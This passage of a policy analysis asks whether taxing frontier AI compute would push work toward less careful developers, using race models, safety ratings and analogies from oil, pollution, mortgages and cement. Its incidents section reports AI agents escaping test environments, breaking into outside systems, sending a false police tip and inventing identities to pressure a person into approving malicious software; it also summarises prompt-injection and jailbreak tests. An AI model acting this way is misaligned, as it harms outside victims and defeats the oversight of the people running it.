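A tax on one lab is only analogous to the restraint in Gan's model, where the slower lab commits to its new pace and keeps it whatever the others do. A taxed lab could change its pace at any time. It might also save money by cutting safety research, an option the model doesn't include.

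The percentages come from an invented scenario, so the direction of the effects is more informative than their size. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then adjusted how much a head start matters until racing labs chose to spend half their compute on research. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%.

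Gan also finds that labs race harder when racing is safer. If every lab had to devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%, racing labs would put all the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. A tax that rewarded safeguards might lose some of its benefit in the same way.

### How much the number of developers matters

A tax that stopped careless entrants first would also reduce the number of developers. In Gan's scenario, that reduction alone lowers the risk.

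| Labs in the race | Share of compute in capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures assume that, at a given research share, the industry is equally dangerous however many labs it contains, so the differences come only from how hard the labs race. If each additional lab also adds its own danger, total risk still rises with the number of labs in the cases Gan calculates, which range from one lab to five.

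A tax that drove out one of three labs would therefore cut the risk by 22 points even if the lab that left was as careful as the others. If it was careless, the benefit would presumably be greater. If it was the most careful of the three, the remaining labs would race less but be more dangerous on average, and we can't tell from Gan's model which effect would be larger.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases risk, because the firms shift spending from safety to speed. The firms in the model compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

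They identify a critical market size above which firms race to AGI even though they expect to lose from reaching it. Below that size, firms expect to gain. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer on one side of the critical size and more dangerous on the other. A tax that reduced every firm's resources would therefore delay AGI, but could make it either safer or more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues' condition on θ implies a similar reversal for a different reason.

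*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which competition forces firms to invest and release systems as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. Leaving the race doesn't protect a developer from a rival's disaster, so it may prefer a bad gamble on winning to the certainty of losing. The participation rule, under which a developer with a negative margin leaves, doesn't account for this. A developer with poor prospects is therefore not necessarily close to quitting, and a small tax may not stop it.

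### When developers expect a rival never to stop

A careful developer may also keep racing because it distrusts the others. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each stops for good. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from having it, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped. Each firm would like to stop if the other did.

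One obstacle is that a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. Another is that it can't be sure the rival would ever stop, because some firms never do.

Suppose that a race carries a 63% chance of disaster in its first year and that news of a stop takes two years to arrive on average. With Fudenberg and Koh's other example values, their formulas give three outcomes, depending on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other would be willing to stop:

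| Believed chance that the rival is willing to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Willing firms may stop at once or race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | Two willing firms will probably stop |

In the last group, if each firm thought there was a 50% chance that the other was willing to stop, two firms that were both willing to stop would race forever at most about 4% of the time.

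These thresholds are low because the race in the example is so dangerous that stopping is attractive even if the rival probably won't follow. If the chance of disaster in the first year were 45% instead of 63%, the same formulas would give a trust threshold of about 38%. When the danger is low enough compared with the profits, firms race whatever they believe about each other.

A careful developer might see an untaxed developer abroad, or one that dismisses the danger, as a rival that will never stop. Restraint would then seem pointless, even to a careful developer that wanted it. A tax could still make frontier work too expensive for the careful developer, but policymakers couldn't count on that developer to hold back in the hope that others would follow.

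When firms learn faster what their rivals are doing, a firm is more willing to stop first, because its rival will find out and respond sooner. But each firm is also tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped, which can undo a plan for both to stop at the same time.

In Fudenberg and Koh's other model, where firms can pause and restart, restraint is easier to sustain when safety research moves faster and when firms care more about the future. The firms in that model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be even easier if firms also counted some of the harm to society. Replacing a careful firm with a careless one would therefore make a shared slowdown less likely.

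### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

Jensen and colleagues' results depend on developers cutting corners when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the experiment with racing pairs, directly tests for similar behavior, though in individuals recruited online rather than companies.

In each round, safe development moved a participant forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. The unsafe choice also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

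Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 90% group who had chosen unsafely in half the rounds faced a 45% chance.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Participants in the 60% and 90% groups chose unsafe development about equally often, and a separate test of how willing people were to take risks didn't predict their choices in the race.

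The finding in the title came from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their rivals. When the players were tied and a participant had just chosen safely, an unsafe choice by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the participant would choose unsafely next.

Falling behind had a weaker effect. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing unsafely by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another that left out each player's first choice. When the participant had chosen unsafely and the rival safely, a lead was no longer associated with safer choices and may have been associated with riskier ones.

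The analysis can't establish that falling behind caused the riskier choices, because a player's position resulted from earlier choices by both players. Players also bore the risks they took, while a frontier developer imposes much of its risk on others. Nobody in the experiment paid a tax, so it is weak evidence that a careful company would become less careful if a tax caused it to fall behind.

### Safety rules that reduce safety

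A policy can also change how developers divide safety work among themselves. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines a supply chain in which one company builds a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a field such as medicine or law. They share the revenue, and both can invest in making the product safer.

Suppose that without regulation the first company brings the model to a safety level of 6 and the specialist raises it to 10. The government then requires the specialist to reach at least 8. Because the specialist must now reach 8 whatever the first company does, the first company stops at 3. The specialist does the extra work to reach 8 but goes no further, so the final product is less safe than it would be without the rule.

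Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires whenever costs rise with the square of investment and both companies would have invested in safety and performance anyway. Only requirements set at or below the level the companies would have reached without them cause this harm, and they don't cause it when they apply only to the company that builds the general-purpose model. Suitable requirements for both companies can make the product safer and raise both their profits, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

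The policy in this model is a minimum standard rather than a tax, and the two companies are partners, not rivals in a race. A charge on companies that adapt open-weight models might still have a similar effect if it gave the original developer a reason to leave the safety work to those companies.

### What the models agree on

In all the race models, developers competing for a prize take more risk than they would if they chose together. Slowing one developer therefore does much less good than slowing all of them.

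These models give less support to the idea that rivals would speed up to replace the work a taxed developer gives up. In Gan's model, rivals speed up only if there are at least three labs and the prize is fairly small. In *Racing to Ruin*, the rival that never stops carries on at the same speed. As in the earlier examples, with such a rival the tax achieves less than hoped if every developer's work adds to the danger, but it can be harmful if only the winner can cause the disaster.

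A developer's caution can also change in these models. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers spend more on safety when they have a comfortable lead and less when they are under pressure, so a tax can change how careful a developer is as well as how much work it does. The strength of this effect depends on θ, on whether the developer fears disaster or only misjudges it, and on how close the race is.

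| Model | Do developers differ in caution? | Can developers enter or leave? | Does the price of compute change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gan | No | No, but Gan compares races with different numbers of labs | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Only in that some never stop | They can stop for good, but nobody can enter | No |

Deciding between the two claims would require a model with all three features. Without such a model, the answer depends on facts about the developers, starting with whether those that would pay the most tax are more careful than the others.

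## Are the developers who would pay most also the more careful?

Both rival claims assume that large, established developers take more care than startups, open-weight projects and foreign developers. If they don't, work that moves to an untaxed rival becomes no more dangerous, and there is less benefit in stopping small entrants first.

Nobody can observe caution directly, because it depends on expected harm, and most of that harm has never happened. The evidence comes from developers' published safety policies, their spending and staff, the grades outsiders give them, and what they and their models have done.

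### Safety policies and staff

A safety framework is a developer's policy listing dangerous capabilities and the protections it promises to have before it trains or releases a model with those capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have not, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

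All five companies with frameworks are American, which may reflect the law as much as their caution, since California requires large developers to publish a framework. Chinese regulators rely more on filings and security assessments before release, and the Future of Life Institute warns that this may partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises. But the institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks.

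A framework lets outsiders check a developer against its own promises, but it doesn't show that the developer keeps them. The institute's reviewers noted that nothing in xAI's procedures ties the decision to release a model to whether it has crossed a danger threshold.

Numbers for safety staff are harder to find. In the institute's survey, Z.ai reported at least ten technical staff working on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's refusals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their safety teams but gave no headcount. A headcount alone also doesn't show what share of a laboratory's staff works on safety.

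Large developers can spend more on safety in total. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation promised in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion within a year, partly in outside safety research and testing. That might make the world safer without making OpenAI's own training any more careful. For a compute tax, it would be more useful to know the share of computing that each developer devotes to safety, which we can't work out from headcounts or donations.

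### Independent ratings

For the July 2026 index, seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to June 3. Each reviewer graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Published framework |
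|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The three leaders are well ahead, but the rest of the ranking doesn't follow company size. Meta, one of the world's largest companies, scored half as high as Anthropic. Alibaba is far larger than Z.ai and scored almost the same. xAI scored below both, although the computing it used to train Grok 4 exceeded all the legal thresholds described earlier. A tax on large developers would therefore fall on some of the worst-rated companies as well as the best.

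The scores also partly measure openness. The institute relies mainly on public information and says it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. The four companies that did not answer its survey took the last four places.

The current-harms grade is closer to a measure of results, because it combines tests of models' behavior with companies' records of serious incidents. On this grade, Z.ai and Alibaba are only one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and ahead of Meta, which reviewers marked down partly because of a $375 million jury finding on child safety. But a good record on everyday harms is weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe.

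Mistral told the news agency AFP that the institute's framework did not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. A developer that gives its models away can't monitor how people use them, so it will score badly on any indicator that rewards monitoring. The low score is partly a result of the scoring method, but the lack of monitoring is also dangerous.

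The index excludes all the well-funded startups without revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, because the institute chose companies mainly by the performance of their released models. Moonshot and Amazon are missing too. The ratings therefore don't cover several of the developers most likely to take over work from taxed rivals.

The scores also don't measure expected harm per unit of work, which the break-even calculation needs. Anthropic's score is three times Z.ai's, but that doesn't mean Z.ai is three times as dangerous per unit of work, because reviewers graded safety practices, and expected harm also depends on what a model can do. A developer with better practices could still cause more expected harm if its models were much more capable. Several reviewers described both Anthropic and OpenAI as racing toward AI that improves itself, at the risk of permanently losing control of it.

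### Safeguards on open-weight models

Governments have tested some models' safeguards themselves, so the results don't depend on what developers disclose. CAISI compared GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, with American models in their publicly available form.

GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when testers used published tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing attack software without an openly malicious purpose. It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models.

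CAISI also tested whether an attacker could hijack the model by hiding instructions in an email or document. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It resisted attacks tailored to each model for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. On these tests, Z.ai was more careful than its Chinese competitors and mostly less careful than the large American developers.

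Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a similar weakness. When UK AISI and CAISI tested it, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attack software or carry out offensive cyber operations. The testers had turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so the results don't show how well those safeguards would have worked.

These tests measured open-weight models with their safeguards in place. A criminal willing to remove those safeguards may find a well-guarded open-weight model as useful as an unguarded one.

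Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had tested its ability to replace a model with an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, but such a replacement would not affect downloaded copies.

The best reason to consider open-weight developers less careful is that they publish their models' weights. This has little to do with a developer's size, since large companies such as Amazon and Alibaba also publish models. But open-weight models trail the frontier by several months, which gives defenders some time to prepare.

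### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). Its investigators believed the agents were looking for solutions to the test. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with such tests. OpenAI later disclosed that the agents had also accessed four other services (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*).

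Anthropic said the same month that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes two more incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October. One model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Another, Mythos 5, invented identities during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute and used them to pressure a real person into approving malicious software. Anthropic found the model very hard to divert, even after telling it that real people were involved.

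Meta reported in August that one of its models had exploited another company's security flaw during an evaluation, according to *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026).

OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in August. After another escape in September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models wherever they could use outside tools, according to the Associated Press. It also withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

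These incidents are evidence against the premise that the largest developers are careful. The reviewers had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, but their evidence ended in June, before the Hugging Face breach. They had already noticed a relevant weakness in OpenAI's process, which was that many of its staff had been using a model before outside testing was finished.

The pauses are some evidence that the developers are careful. The companies lost time by pausing, and a company can withhold a model only if it has not already published it. But the companies paused after their agents had broken into other people's systems, and a more careful developer might have paused earlier.

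### Do careful developers report more incidents?

A developer that looks hard for incidents will find more of them. Suppose two developers each have 100 escapes. The first detects 80 and publishes them all, while the second detects 10 and publishes 5. The first then looks 16 times worse to the public, even though both had the same number of escapes.

OpenAI's record shows that detection can be slow. Its public list had 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from May and June, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), a Romanian report based on *Fortune*. In one, a model looking for public information entered an organization's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of private data. OpenAI had just published four cases from June, three of which it discovered only in August or September. A developer that never went back through its logs would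 have missed those three.

Incidents can also share a cause. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases reportedly involved the same testing vendor (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*). A mistake by the vendor could appear on the record of every developer that paid for testing, while a developer that skipped the tests would keep a clean record. So a small laboratory's lack of reported escapes is weak evidence that it is careful.

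But a developer that finds an incident may not report it. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the July breach first. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had made 27 incidents public after telling investigators about more than 80. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that all large developers face such risks and that the suit singles out one company, according to Inc. Russia (2026).

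### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's old safety policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections each required. Anthropic had also committed to pausing development if its protections fell short (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, made pausing depend partly on competitors. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

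PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Firstpost, the company also told Business Insider that competition had grown and effective regulation was lacking. A careful developer could reason the same way and stay in the market despite a tax.

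People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a supporter who had pushed for the change wrote that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

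A company with products to sell has a reason to say that pausing would be useless. But the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause, in some cases because of what competitors might do. All four companies are the highest-rated developers in its index, so even their caution appears to depend on their rivals.

A tax could change this caution by changing how far ahead the leading developer is. Suppose a developer will pause for safety only if it leads by at least three months, and its lead is four months. If a tax delays only that developer by two months, its lead falls to two months and it no longer pauses. If the tax delays both the developer and its rival by two months, the lead is still four months and the developer still pauses. If the tax delays only the rival by two months, the lead grows to six months.

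The pauses in the summer of 2026 show that developers sometimes stop without waiting for competitors. But those pauses lasted only weeks and followed embarrassing failures. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support having the option of a broader halt, but only if several leading companies stop together under terms that everyone can verify, and neither has offered to stop first.

### How strong is the link between size and caution?

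A developer's size alone is only weakly linked to how careful it is. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do more documented safety work than the Chinese developers and Mistral, and CAISI's test results for Z.ai are consistent with this. If a tax moved work from those three companies to developers that publish their models with weaker safeguards, risk per unit of work would probably rise. Moving work from xAI to Z.ai might not raise that risk at all. For startups that have released nothing, there is almost no evidence either way.

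Better incident data would help most in answering this question. A fair comparison needs the number of escapes per hour of agent activity, with the same people searching every developer's logs in the same way. If a large developer had 80 escapes in 8 million hours and a small one had 10 in 500,000 hours, the small one would have an eighth as many escapes but twice the rate. Auditors would also need to record how serious each escape was, since a false tip to the police and a break-in at a hospital should not count equally.

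Auditors could also measure what share of its computing a developer uses for safety and how long it delays a model that fails a safety test. Comparing both figures before and after the developer gained or lost a lead would show how it responds to pressure, and would be stronger evidence than its policy about what it might do.

OpenAI has started to let four outside research groups examine its models, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. Even with full access, the four groups would learn about only one large developer. To compare large developers with small ones, they would need the same access at companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and the new startups.

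## What happened when other hazardous industries were taxed or regulated unevenly?

No government has charged AI developers for the risks they create, so there is no direct evidence of which developers such a charge would stop. But governments have taxed or regulated oil drillers, factories, mortgage lenders and cement makers unevenly, and economists have studied which firms cut back and who took over their work.

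### When Texas made drillers buy bonds

The best evidence that a charge can stop careless firms before careful ones comes from Texas. An oil company is supposed to plug a well at the end of its life, but if the company has gone bankrupt, the state is left with an "orphan well". In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas producers to buy a bond, a kind of insurance that pays for damage the company can't cover. Each company had to comply when it renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003.

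*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used state records to compare the industry before and after the rule. Many small companies left, while the largest ones barely reacted. The exit rates below come from the paper's online appendix, which counts years from March to February.

| Size of company | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
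| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

These were very small businesses. A company in the smallest fifth took in less than about $27,000 a year.

Small companies had also been more likely to abandon wells. Among companies that left the industry in the three years before the rule was fully in force, those in the smallest 80% orphaned about 9 wells for every 100 leases they had operated, while large companies orphaned fewer than 2. Afterward, the rate for small companies fell to about 3. Statewide, the number of wells orphaned by departing companies fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter per lease.

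Boomhower found that when small companies gave up production, most of it moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production, which may have done more harm than good, stopped. Leases moved the same way. In the year the rule took effect, 12.8% of the better leases held by the smallest 60% of companies changed hands, compared with 3.9% in the surrounding years. The largest companies sold no more of their leases than usual.

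This matches the second rival claim almost exactly, since the companies with the least capital left and more careful ones took over. But according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, insurers based each driller's premium for the bond on its safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. The small drillers with the worst records left the market. Texas therefore tested something close to a tax on expected harm, as estimated by insurers. The Texas case doesn't show that a flat tax on oil would have sorted careful companies from careless ones.

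The rule covered all of Texas within a year, so Boomhower compared Texas with Louisiana, which had no such rule change, to check whether something else had caused the changes. Relative to Louisiana, exits rose by 7.5 percentage points, slightly more than in the Texas figures alone. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from wells) per active drilling rig fell by 66% in the Texas figures alone and by 51% relative to Louisiana. Louisiana's figures are noisy because it has far fewer companies. Boomhower also couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so the fall could have come from careless companies leaving, the rest taking more care, or both.

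Even with the bonds, Texas still had nearly 8,900 inactive wells without an established owner in May 2025, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). If departing companies had orphaned 3 wells a month since 2003, they would have left only about 800. Most of the others must have been orphaned earlier, or companies began abandoning wells faster again after the years Boomhower studied.

### A charge in advance and a bill that bankruptcy cancels

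Texas drillers could already be held liable for damage before 2001, but a company with few assets could escape most of the bill through bankruptcy. Comparing four hypothetical drillers shows how this affects who stays in business. Each expects to make $20,000 from a well before paying for any damage, and an accident would cost $500,000. The careful drillers have a 1% chance of an accident and the careless ones 10%. The large companies could pay the full $500,000, while the small ones have only $10,000 to lose.

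The table shows each driller's expected profit under liability alone, under liability plus a flat $16,000 tax, and under a bond that covers all the damage for a premium equal to the expected harm.

| Driller | Liability alone | Liability and flat tax | Full bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, careful | $15,000 | −$1,000, leaves | $15,000 |
| Large, careless | −$30,000, leaves | −$46,000, leaves | −$30,000, leaves |
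| Small, careful | $19,900 | $3,900 | $15,000 |
| Small, careless | $19,000 | $3,000 | −$30,000, leaves |

Liability alone stops only the large careless company, which has the money to pay damages. Adding the flat tax also drives out the large careful company, because it is the only one left that expects to pay for its accidents in full, while the small careless company stays. The bond stops both careless companies and lets both careful ones continue.

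The bond works this well only because the insurer can tell the companies apart. If it charged all four the average premium of $27,500, none would drill. A flat tax above $20,000 would also stop all four. So a charge that small firms can't escape removes the advantage they get from bankruptcy, but it doesn't necessarily favor careful firms.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied what firms do when liability is the only penalty they face for hazards such as workplace exposures that cause disease many years later. The delay gives a company time to arrange its affairs so that victims have little to collect. In particular, a large company can hand the dangerous part of its production to a separate, smaller firm. Ringleb and Wiggins link changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to more small corporations entering risky sectors.

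This is the clearest historical case for the first rival claim, but a rise in the number of small firms doesn't show how many people they harmed. Other economic changes in the 1970s could also have contributed to the rise in the same sectors.

Later evidence on toxic spills is less worrying, because it suggests that total harm can fall even if firms exploit bankruptcy to limit their liability. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared American states that, at different times, introduced strict liability for pollution, which makes polluters pay even if they were not negligent. After allowing for the possibility that states adopted the rule in response to their pollution, the paper found that it reduced both the number and the severity of accidental releases. Small firms may have moved into riskier production processes, since bankruptcy partly sheltered them from liability, but there were not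 necessarily more small firms.

The two studies suggest different things to watch for in AI. A large developer might hand its riskiest training to an independent contractor with few assets, as Ringleb and Wiggins would predict. California's rule for adding up the revenue of affiliated companies would not cover a contractor that the developer doesn't control. Alternatively, existing small laboratories might take on more dangerous projects, which a count of new startups would miss.

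### Clean-air rules that fell on big factories

American air-quality policy has burdened large factories more than small ones. Since 1978, the federal government has classified each county by whether its air meets national standards. In a county that fails the standard for ozone, the main ingredient of smog, a new polluting factory has to install the cleanest equipment in existence, whatever it costs. In a county that meets it, large new factories face milder requirements and small ones face none.

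Becker and Henderson, in *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries*, used factory records from 1963 to 1992 to compare how many new plants opened in dirty counties, which had stricter rules, and in clean ones. The stricter rules reduced openings by 26% to 45%, depending on the industry. These figures overstate the fall in the national total because they measure the gap between counties. A company that built in a clean county to avoid the rules adds to that gap twice, as a loss in the dirty county and a gain in the clean one.

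Becker and Henderson's earlier working paper, *Effects of Air Quality Regulation on Decisions of Firms in Polluting Industries* (1997), compared factories owned by multi-plant corporations with single-plant firms in organic chemicals, metal containers, plastics and wood furniture. The corporate factories were typically about ten times as large. In three of the four industries, corporations began avoiding counties with strict air quality rules about five years before single-plant firms did.

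This was partly because regulators went after the biggest polluters first. Officials and plant managers interviewed in Rhode Island said inspectors visited small factories once or twice a decade, or never. In the early years, regulators often didn't know that a small plant existed or that it emitted the relevant chemicals. A law that covers small firms can therefore still exempt them in practice.

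The shift toward small firms lasted longest in the metal container industry. The following figures combine the plant counts and average sales in Becker and Henderson's working paper.

| Metal container industry | 1972 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate plants | About 416 | About 311 |
| Single-plant firms | About 131 | About 167 |
| Single-plant firms' share of plants | 24% | 35% |
| Single-plant firms' share of sales | About 3% | About 4.5% |

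Small firms' share of plants rose from a quarter to a third, but they still made less than 5% of sales. If small plants caused five times as much pollution per dollar of sales as large ones, the same ratio as between the two AI developers in the earlier example, the shift would have raised the industry's pollution per dollar by about 5%. Large plants could have offset this by cutting their own pollution per dollar by about 6%, which cleaner equipment could plausibly achieve. Similarly, the number of new AI laboratories that a tax encouraged would be a poor guide to how much frontier work they did.

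In organic chemicals, the shift toward small firms did not last. Single-plant firms opened 111 factories between 1967 and 1972, and 176 between 1977 and 1982, when the stricter system was new. Many opened in clean counties where the industry had never operated. Lighter regulation had attracted entrants, but many could not run a profitable factory. Of the 55 single-plant firms that opened in clean counties in the second period, only 10 were still there five years later, when about 25 would have been normal. By 1992, corporations owned almost the same share of the industry's plants as they had 20 years before.

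The national shift toward small firms is weaker evidence than the shift between counties, because Becker and Henderson inferred it from changes over time that could have had other causes. They call drawing conclusions from such changes "more an exercise in persuasion, than presentation of hard evidence". Their published article concludes that the shift to small plants contributed to environmental damage, but they did not measure how much each plant polluted. Without emissions data for small and large plants, nobody can calculate the break-even leakage.

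The rules also protected old factories, which could keep equipment that new factories were not allowed to install. In organic chemicals, a typical corporate plant that opened between 1967 and 1972 had an estimated 94% chance of surviving five years, compared with 56% for one that opened in the previous period. Becker and Henderson think owners kept old plants running to avoid the cost of new ones. An AI tax that covered only new training runs could lead developers to keep selling older models with weaker safeguards.

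### Mortgage lending outside the banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators tightened the rules for banks. Shadow banks, which lend without taking deposits, escaped much of this tightening. Their share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, according to *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018).

Regulation was not the only possible cause of shadow banks' growth, because online lenders were improving at the same time. Buchak and colleagues therefore studied four changes that burdened banks more in some places than in others, including higher capital requirements and a wave of mortgage lawsuits. They found that banks lent less where the burden was heavier and that shadow banks filled part of the gap, so leakage was partial.

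Their 2017 working paper attributes about 60% of the growth in shadow banking to regulation and about 30% to technology. Those estimates come from a model of the mortgage market, so they depend more on assumptions than the local comparisons do. Borrowers also paid online lenders 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more in interest, apparently for convenience. Customers who leave a taxed AI developer for an untaxed one might likewise have reasons other than price.

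Shadow banks' larger market share doesn't mean they made worse loans, so it doesn't show whether the shift increased the risk to the public. According to Buchak and colleagues' presentation of the study, the largest shadow banks went out of business right after the crisis, and the sector grew again in the following years. An observer in 2009 could have concluded that lightly regulated lenders were the first to fail, but by 2015 they were taking over the banks' business. A tax on AI that took effect during a slump in investment could also remove weak entrants at first, and new ones could appear when money was plentiful again.

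### Foreign competitors and the price of carbon

Cement is well suited to studying leakage across borders because making it releases a lot of carbon dioxide and foreign producers can ship it in. In *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2016) simulated how several ways of pricing carbon would affect the American cement industry. Their model follows firms' decisions over time, so a carbon price can change the size of the industry as well as its output in a given year.

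When American plants have to pay for carbon and foreign ones do not, imports rise and offset part of the reduction in emissions. Fowlie and colleagues also consider the limited local competition among cement makers, who already produce less and charge more than they would in a competitive market. Suppose the last ton a firm sells is worth $100 to the buyer, costs $70 to make and does $20 of climate damage. The ton is worth making, since its full cost is $90. But a $20 carbon price could lead the firm to raise its price and stop selling that ton.

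In the simulation, a carbon price that covers all the damage can leave society worse off when both problems are combined. That result includes losses to cement buyers as well as climate damage, so total emissions did not necessarily rise. A tax on frontier AI could likewise reduce total risk and still leave society worse off if it stopped enough useful work.

Fowlie and colleagues also tested policies that return some of the money to producers according to their output, or that charge importers for the carbon in their cement. Policies with these features can produce a net gain.

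A simulation can predict much more leakage than researchers later measure, because the real policy is often softer than the simulated one. The European Union, for example, has given industries exposed to foreign competition many of their carbon permits for free. Suppose a plant emits a million tons of carbon dioxide a year and a permit costs €50 a ton. In a simulation without free permits, moving abroad saves the plant €50 million a year. If it receives 80% of its permits for free, and only while it keeps operating, moving saves it €10 million. A researcher could correctly find that the plant stayed, but that would be weak evidence of what it would do at the full price.

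A cement plant lasts for decades, so its owner may keep running it after a carbon price takes effect and build the next one in another country. A five-year study would miss most of that shift, while a long-run simulation would include it. Researchers also usually measure leakage by comparing firms that pay the carbon price with similar firms that don't. If the lost production spreads thinly across competitors in many countries, it may not show up in any one firm's records.

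Simulations can err too, because they rely on assumptions about how easily customers switch to foreign suppliers. A buyer who trusts a local producer, for example, may stay despite a higher price. So we can't assume that the difference between a prediction and a measurement is all error in the prediction.

An AI tax would raise the same difficulties. If a government taxed compute at 1% with generous exemptions and no work moved, that would be weak evidence about the effects of a 30% tax without exemptions. AI work could move faster than cement production, since a developer can rent foreign machines without building a plant if suppliers have spare chips and export controls allow it.

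### What carries over to AI

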